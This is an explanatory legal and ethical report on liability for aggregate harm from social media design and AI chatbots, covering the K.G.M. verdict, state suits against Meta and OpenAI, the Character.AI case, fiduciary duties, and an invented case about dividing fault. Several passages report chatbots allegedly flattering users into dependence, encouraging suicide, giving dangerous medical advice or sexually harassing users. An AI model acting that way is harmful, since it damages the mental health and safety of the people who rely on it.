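The jurors answered yes to all seven questions for both Meta and YouTube. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million as punishment. Meta's share was 70% and YouTube's 30%. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required.

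Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, reports that the judge told jurors to consider only the design and operation of the platforms, and not to hold a company liable for allowing or recommending other people's content. The jurors were not asked which videos had harmed K.G.M., or on which evenings. Under the third and fourth questions, a company that should have known about the danger is treated like one that did, though philosophers disagree about whether it should be.

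California's test of causation is whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. This wording resembles the material contribution that was enough for Wardlaw, the foundry worker with dust in his lungs, but the guidance for judges says that the definition includes the but-for test. An optional sentence tells jurors that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened on a better-designed Instagram, so K.G.M. didn't have to show that any one session made a difference.

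Causation is even simpler to explain when the claim is that a company failed to warn, because the claim concerns one omission instead of thousands of small acts, and a witness can say what she would have done differently. K.G.M.'s mother learned about the dangers of social media from an episode of the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. Such testimony is easy to give in hindsight, however, and hard to check.

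Before the trial, Meta asked Kuhl to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings. If she had agreed, Meta could have tried to show that each feature, considered alone, had done too little to matter, which is the no-difference argument in legal form. Kuhl refused in November 2025 because California procedure doesn't allow a ruling on an issue that wouldn't dispose of a whole claim (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She also pointed to evidence that the way Instagram interacted with K.G.M. "over time" had contributed to her injury. Because the refusal rests on a rule of procedure, courts elsewhere may be more willing to rule on each part of a pattern separately.

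### The case for the companies

Meta blamed K.G.M.'s troubles on a turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which Calvert quotes, noted that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child. YouTube's data showed that she averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its infinite-scroll feed of short videos. This is a good answer to a claim about Shorts, but Shorts only launched in 2020, and K.G.M. also blamed autoplay, which plays one ordinary video after another.

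Under California's test, other causes defeat a claim only if they would have produced the same harm on their own. Kuhl compared the jury's task to that in an employment case where a woman becomes depressed after being wrongfully sacked during a divorce. The companies may present evidence of other causes even when it is painful. In another of the coordinated cases, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of a sexual assault as a possible cause of the claimant's problems, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*.

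Light use of a platform can be a bigger obstacle to a plaintiff's case than a difficult childhood. The second test case concerned R.K.C., a boy from Florida who settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but not with Meta. Meta's lawyers argued that he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. The Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports that he dropped his claim against Meta in July 2026, days before jury selection, without receiving any money from the company. Lawyers disagree about how much to read into such a tactical decision, but daily use was evidently not enough to make Meta pay.

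The companies also argued that K.G.M.'s experts had picked favourable studies and couldn't separate the effects of the design from those of the content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl let the jury hear most of the disputed testimony of one of these experts, Gary Goldfield. She relied on *Garner v BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a California appeal court let an expert testify that diesel exhaust had probably contributed to a man's lymphoma, although no study had established that diesel exhaust causes lymphoma. In such cases a judge checks whether the expert reasoned soundly and leaves the jury to decide whether the expert is right. Texas judges are much stricter and generally want evidence that an exposure more than doubled the risk.

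One part of Kuhl's reasoning is weak. Many of the studies found links between social media use and poor mental health without looking at what young people had watched, and she thought this tended to suggest that the design was responsible. But a study that doesn't record what people watched can't rule out that harmful videos caused the whole effect. The links may also exist because unhappy teenagers scroll more. Ten jurors found the evidence about K.G.M. convincing, but their verdict adds nothing to the scientific evidence on infinite scroll.

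The companies also argued that an empty feed wouldn't keep anyone awake, so any harm must come from the content, and Section 230 protects them from liability for that. They are right that infinite scroll needs content to work, but a teenager who scrolls until three in the morning loses sleep whichever videos she watches. Judge Kuhl answered that Section 230 bars claims that blame a company for publishing something, but not every claim in which content was one of the necessary causes.

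Free speech is the hardest defence to answer. Meta argued that its choices about how to organise and present posts are expression protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Kuhl thought that endless scroll was unlike an editor's selection because it affects people regardless of what they see. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar quoted by Calvert, replies that all media try to keep their audience, and that novels and television series use cliffhangers to do so. Novels end, unlike endless scroll, but television channels also run continuously. If juries can punish a company for holding people's attention, someone has to distinguish negligent design from ordinary storytelling, and neither the verdict nor Kuhl's rulings do so very clearly.

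In June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, as So (2026) reports in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, and YouTube followed less than a week later. Kuhl is a trial judge, so an appeals court could still reject her reading of Section 230 and the First Amendment, which would put thousands of similar claims at risk.

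### Suing without a patient

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the case was about Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, a different harm from compulsive use. The case is relevant here because of what the state did and didn't have to prove.

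K.G.M. had to show that the platforms had harmed her, while New Mexico had to show only that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law. The jury set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, according to the Daily Citizen's *Juries in California, New Mexico Rule Against Meta*, so the $375 million total represents 75,000 violations. Counting violations is much easier than determining which children a platform has harmed and by how much.

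The advantage is clearest in the invented example of a chatbot that causes 23,000 extra cases of depression but leaves no user able to win a claim. If the company had told the public that its product was safe for people's mental health, a state could use the extra cases as evidence that this was untrue, without having to identify the people affected.

Part of the causation problem remains, because the state still has to show that the safety claim was misleading. This takes evidence about users in general, which a large trial or a holdback experiment can provide. The state could also use internal documents showing that the company doubted its own assurances. One disadvantage is that the penalty goes to the state, so a harmed user may get nothing. Another is that a company that promises less is harder to accuse of deception.

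New Mexico also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health. A judge heard that part of the case without a jury. On 6 August 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the court had ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to abate harms to young people. Nuisance claims fit harms spread thinly over a population, because the remedy is money to reduce the problem, which nobody has to divide among victims. School districts have tried a similar approach. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026) summarises the claim of the Breathitt school district, which says it spent heavily on the mental health and behaviour of students who had come to use the platforms compulsively. A district can point to extra costs across all its students without diagnosing any one of them, but it still has to show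 that the platforms were responsible for those costs.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 a federal jury in Oakland began hearing claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia.

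The headline figure of $17.1 billion is a ceiling. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that Meta guaranteed $12 billion, and that the rest depends on its rivals accepting similar restrictions and paying a comparable amount. The payments run over ten years. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, and Bansal and Hendrix describe the main changes for users aged 13 to 17:

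| Feature | New rule |
|---|---|
| Total time | Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Push notifications | Off during school hours unless a supervising parent changes this |
| Feed | A chronological, non-personalised feed available as an option |
| Likes and reactions | Counts hidden by default |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Banned |

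The daily limit falls to one hour if the rivals join in (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

A daily limit suits an aggregate harm well because it reduces total exposure without anyone having to decide which minute caused the damage. But the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, one of the main features in K.G.M.'s case, and it includes nothing for adults.

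Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the terms as a consent judgment, so they are a court order that Meta can't drop at will. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The reports will apparently be confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience. A company could pass a much easier check, such as whether a time limit works, without reducing that harm.

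Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury never reached a verdict, so the settlement doesn't establish that Instagram harmed anyone. The sum is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The four states were seeking roughly $200 billion, and Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. A company facing even a small chance of losing that much might pay $12 billion to end a weak case. The agreement leaves individuals and school districts free to continue their own suits.

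Some critics of the settlement argue that the First Amendment would prevent a legislature from imposing some of these changes. If they are right, other states can't copy those terms into a statute, and the limits may end when the ten-year agreement does.

### What Garcia decided about chatbots

The leading chatbot case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims and that the app wasn't a product, so the law on defective products didn't apply.

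On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, as Moen describes, but dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left that question open until she had more evidence, and agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

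She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of defects were the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

Conway's distinction resembles the one Kuhl drew between design and content, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. Sycophancy harms users through what the replies say, whereas infinite scroll keeps a teenager awake whatever she is watching. A chatbot's memory setting, notifications and lack of a stopping point are fairly clearly parts of the app, but a provider could argue that agreeing with a user is an expression within the app. The claimant's best answer is that a general tendency to agree is a property of the model, which engineers can change separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their trial. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments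 with full evidence before it.

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for people suing chatbot companies, since it protects companies from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Section 230 wasn't among the main defences that Conway recorded. Because of Section 230, a platform is more exposed to a claim about a pattern than to one about a single post, while a chatbot company may be exposed to both.

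Garcia never went to trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had settled in principle, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. Three other families' suits against Character.AI also ended that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the public record, and no judge or jury decided whether the app had caused her son's death.

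Three days before that dismissal, Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says it will wind the platform down if nobody offers to keep it running. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) confirms the filing, and KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) names Disney as the buyer. Bankruptcy is an especially serious problem when harms take years to develop, because the company may no longer exist by the time a user realises what has happened.

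### Bad replies and bad patterns in the claims against OpenAI

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law helped file about a dozen suits in California before October 2026, and it and its partners filed four more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on the same day, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had sued in June.

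These claims are still allegations. Some rest on individual replies that any competent reviewer would reject, such as the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a mixture of such replies and patterns across replies. Tech Justice Law (2026) presents three of its new cases mainly as patterns.

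| Who is suing | Allegedly harmful replies | Alleged pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A Florida pastor | Dangerous medical advice that led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism | Little; the advice often came with spiritual guidance |
| A California man with bipolar disorder | Encouragement to attempt suicide | Replies that drove him deeper into his delusions |
| The family of Mathias Habib, 15, who died by suicide | Replies presenting death as freedom | Three months of philosophical conversations |
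| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | None that their lawyers single out | Months of manipulation that ended in psychosis |
| The eight states | Dangerous medical advice and help with suicide or violence | Sycophancy and imitation of human emotion that build dependency |

The Habib case comes closest to an aggregate harm. Philosophers have long argued that life is mostly suffering, and a single reply explaining that view to a curious student would probably pass review, but three months of such replies to a 15-year-old might do harm. This account comes from his family's lawyers, and OpenAI may be able to show that the full transcript looks different or that he had other problems.

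Most claims mix the two kinds because lawyers have good reason to lead with the worst reply they can find. A jury can easily understand it, and it makes a defect much easier to prove. But a jury could then find OpenAI liable for encouraging suicide without deciding whether the hundreds of milder replies would have been enough on their own, so even a run of victories for claimants could leave the question of aggregate harm open. A clear test would need a claimant whose transcript contains nothing shocking, and few lawyers would choose that person for their first trial.

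OpenAI has also argued that it lacked the necessary knowledge. In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument has some merit, because monitors for rare dangers produce many false alarms. It is a better defence to a claim that OpenAI should have spotted one dangerous user than to a claim that it should have noticed how its model responds to users in general.

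The states' suits focus on the second kind of knowledge. They mainly charge that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't, and they cite whistleblowers as evidence that it should have known otherwise. As in New Mexico, the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT made a particular person ill. They do have to show that the assurances were misleading, and the evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. A state can fairly easily show a court a reply that helps someone plan a suicide. To show that ChatGPT causes dependence, it would have to rely on trials that have found small effects or none. That may be why the complaints mostly give examples of physical harm and use sycophancy as evidence of OpenAI's motives.

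## Dividing responsibility among providers, deployers and users

Huamani and Ortutay report that a Los Angeles jury held Meta 70% responsible for K.G.M.'s injuries and YouTube 30%, and split the punitive damages the same way, $2.1 million to $900,000. K.G.M. had used YouTube first, so the jurors evidently considered more than years of use. Responsibility can be harder to divide in a chatbot case, because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the product, and the user wrote one side of every conversation.

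In an invented case, Nora has 1,000 comparable exchanges about her life with three assistants over a year: 600 with Alder, a large provider's general assistant; 300 with Birch, a companion app that a small company built on Alder's model; and 100 with Cedar, a writing tool her employer pays for. All three agree with her too readily. Every reply would pass review, but she gradually stops seeing her friends and becomes depressed. A court accepts that the flattery contributed to her illness.

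### Control, sight, profit and cost

Lawyers and philosophers use several tests to decide who is responsible for a harm like this. One is who controlled the features that made the replies lean one way. Alder trained the model and set its own assistant's memory, so it shaped most of what Nora read, including much of what she read on Birch. Birch wrote its character's personality and chose when to send notifications. Nora decided when to come back and what to disclose, but had little control over how readily the assistants agreed with her.

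Responsibility should also depend on who could see the pattern. Alder could link 600 exchanges, Birch 300 and Cedar 100. Nora was present for all 1,000, but she read them one at a time over a year. This test should count what a company could have learned from its records, whether or not it looked, because otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by not looking.

Considering profit would shift responsibility toward Birch, which sells extra messages and so earns more the longer Nora stays. Cedar earns the same fee however much she confides in it, and Alder charges a flat subscription. Making money isn't a fault, but it can give a company a reason to ignore a problem and the means to pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) cites a California judge's 1944 argument that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its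 customers.

The last test, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed around 1970, assigns the cost of a harm to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose Alder could retrain its model for $1 million and prevent 500 cases like Nora's, some of them on Birch, at $2,000 each. If Birch limited late-night chats, it would lose $200,000 in sales and prevent 40 cases, at $5,000 each. Nora could have closed the apps at no cost, but only if she had known what a year of using them would do. The cost of finding that out also counts, and it is very high for a single user.

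Three of these tests point mainly to Alder, and profit points to Birch. Control should count most, because a company that sees a problem can do little about it without control. Profit is more useful for deciding who should carry insurance than for deciding who did wrong.

### Novels, games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) base responsibility on control after release. Their title alludes to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which was followed by reports of more suicides among young men. They regard talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, in which a character can move people who know it isn't real.

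Goethe chose every word of his novel, but he couldn't rewrite the copies people had bought or watch them read. Game developers leave more to the player, but they can monitor play and change the rules. Riot Games, for example, built a system that detects abusive behaviour in *League of Legends* and responds automatically. A chatbot company decides even less of the story in advance, but it can follow individual conversations and alter the character at any time. Replika reduced erotic role play after its chatbots sexually harassed users.

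Voinea and colleagues conclude that having less say over the content does not reduce a company's responsibility. On their account, people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and prevent, and a company that can monitor and update its product is well placed to do both. Companies also choose to blur the line between fiction and reality, for instance by having a character tell the user it missed her, in a window that looks like any other messaging app. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious safeguards, the company may have to withdraw the product.

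The comparison is convincing about the power to change a product but less complete on slow harms, because Voinea and colleagues focus on immediate and foreseeable harms and leave long-term effects on users' behaviour and self-image to later research. They do expect companies to search their combined records for compulsive use and growing dependence, but they don't specify how thorough that search must be.

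### What a provider owes someone who relies on it

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) addresses that question using fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. Lange starts from three features of long-term chatbot use. The provider has discretion, because it decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and these decisions affect users' mental health, time and judgment. Users are vulnerable, because they can't inspect the training or the tests. They also come to rely on the provider over months of confiding in the assistant, adjusting its settings and sometimes growing fond of it.

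Lange holds that a fiduciary must have discretion and must also have undertaken to act in the other person's interest, with that person reasonably relying on the undertaking. Discretion alone isn't enough, because employers have plenty of it over their employees' welfare and aren't fiduciaries. Nobody at Alder signed such a promise to Nora, but Lange argues that a provider makes one through design, by building an assistant that shows attention and concern and so invites reliance. A denial in the terms of service doesn't cancel the undertaking.

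The strength of the undertaking depends on what the product is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to keep using it. Companion apps qualify easily, as does a general assistant that someone has used for months and given many personal details, but Cedar might not. Four duties apply to any product that qualifies, though a companion app has to do more to meet them than a productivity tool does.

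| Duty | What the company must do | A possible breach in Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not put its own interests above the user's | Birch tunes its character to keep her chatting |
| Care | Make informed decisions and acquire the knowledge they need | Alder never checks whether long-term users withdraw from their friends |
| Good faith | Use its authority only for purposes that fit the relationship | Alder overrides her settings to suit its own idea of how she should live |
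| Candour | Tell her what she needs to know to protect herself | Birch changes its character without notice |

A company can breach its duty of loyalty without hurting anyone, just as a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment does well. Lange has no objection to a provider measuring whether users benefit. Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute, and relying on them is careless at first. It becomes disloyal if the provider knows the scores mislead and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Targets for keeping users or earning more from them create a direct conflict of interest. The provider must remove that conflict or insulate its design decisions from it, for example by having separate teams handle the targets and the design. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

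Candour requires more than a warning at sign-up that the assistant tends to flatter, because users forget the warning or assume that today's conversation is an exception. It also requires disclosing changes to the product. Lange cites research finding that the share of posts about mental health in a companion app's user community rose about fivefold after an undisclosed update.

The duty of good faith is the most debatable. Under it, a provider could not make its assistant challenge users more just because it believed they would be better off, even if that belief was correct. That could leave in place the flattery that harmed Nora. But in Lange's example, nobody has found a pattern of harm. Once monitoring finds one, the duty of care requires the provider to respond.

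### When not knowing is the breach

Care matters most for aggregate harm because it includes a duty to investigate. Nora reads one exchange at a time, while Alder can compare months of use across many people. Lange concludes that a provider is in breach if it could detect a growing harm and doesn't, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm or would have made good decisions had it known. Alder therefore can't plead ignorance, although it could under Parfit's principle C12.

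The duty extends only to reasonable inquiry, and a provider will often say that more monitoring would cost too much. Lange wants outsiders with no commercial tie to the provider to check that claim. They should have access to its training data, monitoring systems and cost models, and be free to publish what they find.

A provider could also choose a system in which it can't see harmful patterns, and say it did so for privacy. Lange considers this legitimate if privacy was the real reason and an evasion if the aim was to avoid knowing. But motives are hard to prove, and the provider's documents will presumably mention privacy either way. It may be more useful to ask whether the provider tried a less intrusive method, such as a holdback experiment. Lange also acknowledges that a duty to know gives the provider more power over users, because it has to observe them more closely.

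The duty would help Nora less in a suit for damages, because Lange describes how companies should organise themselves, not what a court should award. Nora would probably still have to show that if Alder had looked, it would have changed something in time to help her.

### Objections to the fiduciary account

The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries predates chatbots. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe fiduciary duties to their users. The best-known reply is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their post *Symposium*, which introduces a debate on it, summarises their objections.

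Khan and Pozen point out that doctors and lawyers make expert judgments about individual clients, whereas Facebook supplies access to a network. This distinction is much weaker for a chatbot that advises people on their illnesses and marriages. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* approvingly quotes the law professor Nita Farahany, who says, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Khan and Pozen also note that a fiduciary's client normally understands and approves the main terms, while over two-thirds of Facebook users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits. Chatbot users may understand as little about how companies train models, which would weaken their consent but also make them more dependent on the provider's judgment.

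The objection about shareholders is harder to answer, because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for profits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, confirmed that directors' duties are specific to their own firm. Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Delaware law tells directors to pursue profit only within the law. If the law gave companies duties to their users, directors would have to ensure that their companies met those duties, even if that reduced profits. Financial firms already work under similar rules.

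Tuch's reply works only once a legislature or court has made the duty law. Until then, Lange's duties are ethical, while the shareholders' claims have legal force. Even a legal duty wouldn't remove the financial temptation, and Khan and Pozen fear that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from business models and market dominance. Lange proposes the duties in addition to regulation and competition policy, and only for assistants that people use over long periods.

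Supporters also disagree about who owes the duties. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places them on the deployer that put the system in front of a vulnerable user, which would be Birch for 300 of Nora's exchanges. Lange gives each company duties over what it controls, so Alder would answer for how it trained the model and Birch for what it could monitor and change. Lange's version fits this case better because Birch can't retrain Alder's model.

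Neither version easily covers open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Lange leaves them out. If Nora had run one on her laptop, no company would have had her conversations or been able to send her a correction. The developer would be in much the same position as Goethe after publication, though it could still be held responsible for a tendency that tests before release would have revealed. Tying duties to control also gives companies a reason to give up control. The gap is smaller when a business hosts an open model for its customers, because the host can monitor it.

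### The user's share

Nora also made choices, and ignoring them would be condescending. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes users as active participants who negotiate what these relationships mean, within limits set by the design. Many know that the companion isn't a person and use it in addition to their friendships.

California's negligence law reduces a defendant's responsibility to the extent that the injured person's own lack of ordinary care caused the injury. That might include ignoring repeated warnings from friends or switching off a time limit after it had begun to help, but it doesn't include being lonely. Fraser and colleagues treat vulnerability as varying with a person's circumstances and relationships, so a bereavement could make almost anyone vulnerable for a while. Courts generally hold that a defendant must take victims as it finds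 them, so an earlier depression wouldn't count as fault on Nora's part, though it could reduce her damages if she would have become ill anyway.

Legal rules vary widely in how much a claimant's own fault reduces compensation. A claimant who is 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. Many American states use a compromise and refuse compensation only when the claimant's share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%.

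Nora agreed to every exchange, but she agreed to the whole year only if she knew roughly where the habit was leading and could stop without great difficulty. The product would also have to stay much the same, since agreeing to one version isn't agreeing to its replacement, and her wish to continue would have to be her own. Lange warns that systems built for engagement can shift users' preferences towards whatever the system can easily satisfy, in which case the earlier exchanges helped produce the consent to the later ones. A novelist who knows that an assistant flatters her, and has a good idea of how relying on it may harm her, can consent to a year of it. Nora's consent was weak at first. If a friend explained the problem in month eight and she carried on, her share of the responsibility should grow from then, unless by then she could no longer easily stop.

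A general disclaimer does little to change this. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, compares such a disclaimer to a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and drivers shouldn't rely on them.

### Blaming the machine

Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors short accounts of accidents involving AI, such as a deleted set of files and a harmful diet plan. More than a third assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again.

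The AI's share of the blame often didn't all go to the company behind it. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. In 27%, they received more than they would have if everyone's share had grown in proportion. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. In Nora's case the user is also the victim, so both increases would fall on her. The experiment didn't test harm from long use, so the size of the effect for such harm is unknown.

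Under California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysis found no defendant that had succeeded with this argument, but Air Canada had tried it. After its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a bereavement discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

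The bill's final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity, although business groups had feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Under the statute, Alder can't argue that its model drifted into flattery by itself, which rules out one legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that Nora would have become ill anyway, or that she and Birch were more to blame. Nora has to prove as much as before, and the statute doesn't stop jurors from blaming her for what the model did.

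### A worked division

Suppose that Nora's loss is $100,000 and the court finds her 20% at fault. If we assume for now that the three companies were equally careless, and ignore the fact that Birch runs on Alder's model, the remaining 80% is divided among them in proportion to exposure. Alder had 600 of the 1,000 exchanges, so its share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Birch's is 24% and Cedar's is 8%.

| Assumption | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Nora |
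|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow exposure | 48% | 24% | 8% | 20% |
| Only Birch had warning signs, so its exchanges count three times | 30% | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Only Birch had warning signs, and the others weren't at fault | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Alder supplied Birch's model, and they split Birch's share equally | 60% | 12% | 8% | 20% |

Perhaps Nora told only Birch that she had stopped answering her friends' calls. If the others were also careless, but less so, a court could give more weight to Birch's exchanges, though no rule requires it to give them three times as much. People are better at ranking fault than measuring it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the party with more obligation or capacity to prevent the harm received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% expected by chance. But when a juror had described parties identically, their shares of fault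 were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

If Alder and Cedar weren't at fault, the result depends on who bears their 56%. In the table, Birch does. A court could instead split it between Birch and Nora in their original ratio of 24 to 20, so that Birch pays about $54,500 in total. If the court treated the illness as divisible, Birch would pay only $24,000. Depending on the court's approach, Birch's bill could therefore more than triple for the same conduct.

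It also seems wrong for Alder to pay nothing when it had twice as many exchanges as Birch and perhaps saw no warning signs because it never looked. A duty to investigate would again make Alder one of the parties at fault.

Because the companies share a model, some of Birch's 24% may belong to Alder. An equal split of that 24% suits a case where the model's tendency to agree and Birch's character contributed equally. If the flattery came entirely from the model, Alder's total share could rise to 72%. If Birch had instructed a fairly neutral model to adore its users, Alder's share would stay at 48%. The companies can settle by contract who ultimately pays. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

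Under joint and several liability, the percentages stay the same, but Nora could collect the full $80,000 from any of the three companies. If she collected it from Cedar, Cedar would have to recover $72,000 from the other two. The rule matters most if Birch goes bankrupt. With separate liability, Nora would lose Birch's $24,000 and receive $56,000. With joint and several liability, she would still receive $80,000, and Alder would end up paying about $68,600 and Cedar about $11,400. Some courts divide a bankrupt defendant's share among everyone at fault, including the claimant, which would leave Nora with about $73,700.

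In some states, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault is jointly liable. If fault is divided by exposure alone, Alder falls just short of that threshold and owes $48,000. If Alder also supplied Birch's model, its share is 60% and it is liable for the whole $80,000. Whether Nora gets Birch's part could therefore depend on whether Alder supplied the model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for all companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The EU's new product liability rules already allow it among companies liable for the same damage. Joint liability is sensible when nobody can tell which defendant caused which part of an illness. It would give Nora some protection when jurors shift blame between defendants, but not when they shift blame to her. However, a company like Cedar, with 8% of the fault, could have to pay the full $80,000 if the other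 two defendants became insolvent.

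## How the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms answer for systemic risk

In the invented case of Nora, she would have to prove that the assistants' flattery contributed to her depression before any court could divide the blame. A regulator acting under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) doesn't have to prove this. The Act requires the largest online services in the European Union to look for and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide negative effects from the design, functioning or use of a service. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that doesn't look for these risks properly or whose safeguards don't work.

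### From 45 million users to a fine

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, the Commission designates each service, and the duties start four months after it notifies the company. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, counts 28 designated services.

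Article 34 requires a risk assessment at least once a year, and also before the company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It lists four kinds of risk:

1. The spread of illegal content.
2. Harm to fundamental rights, including the rights of children.
3. Harm to elections, public debate and public security.
4. Harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

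Dependence and delusions belong mainly to the fourth kind. The company has to judge how severe and likely each risk is, and how its recommender system and other algorithms affect that risk. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, mention interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions". Under the recitals, companies should also consider information that is legal but adds to a risk.

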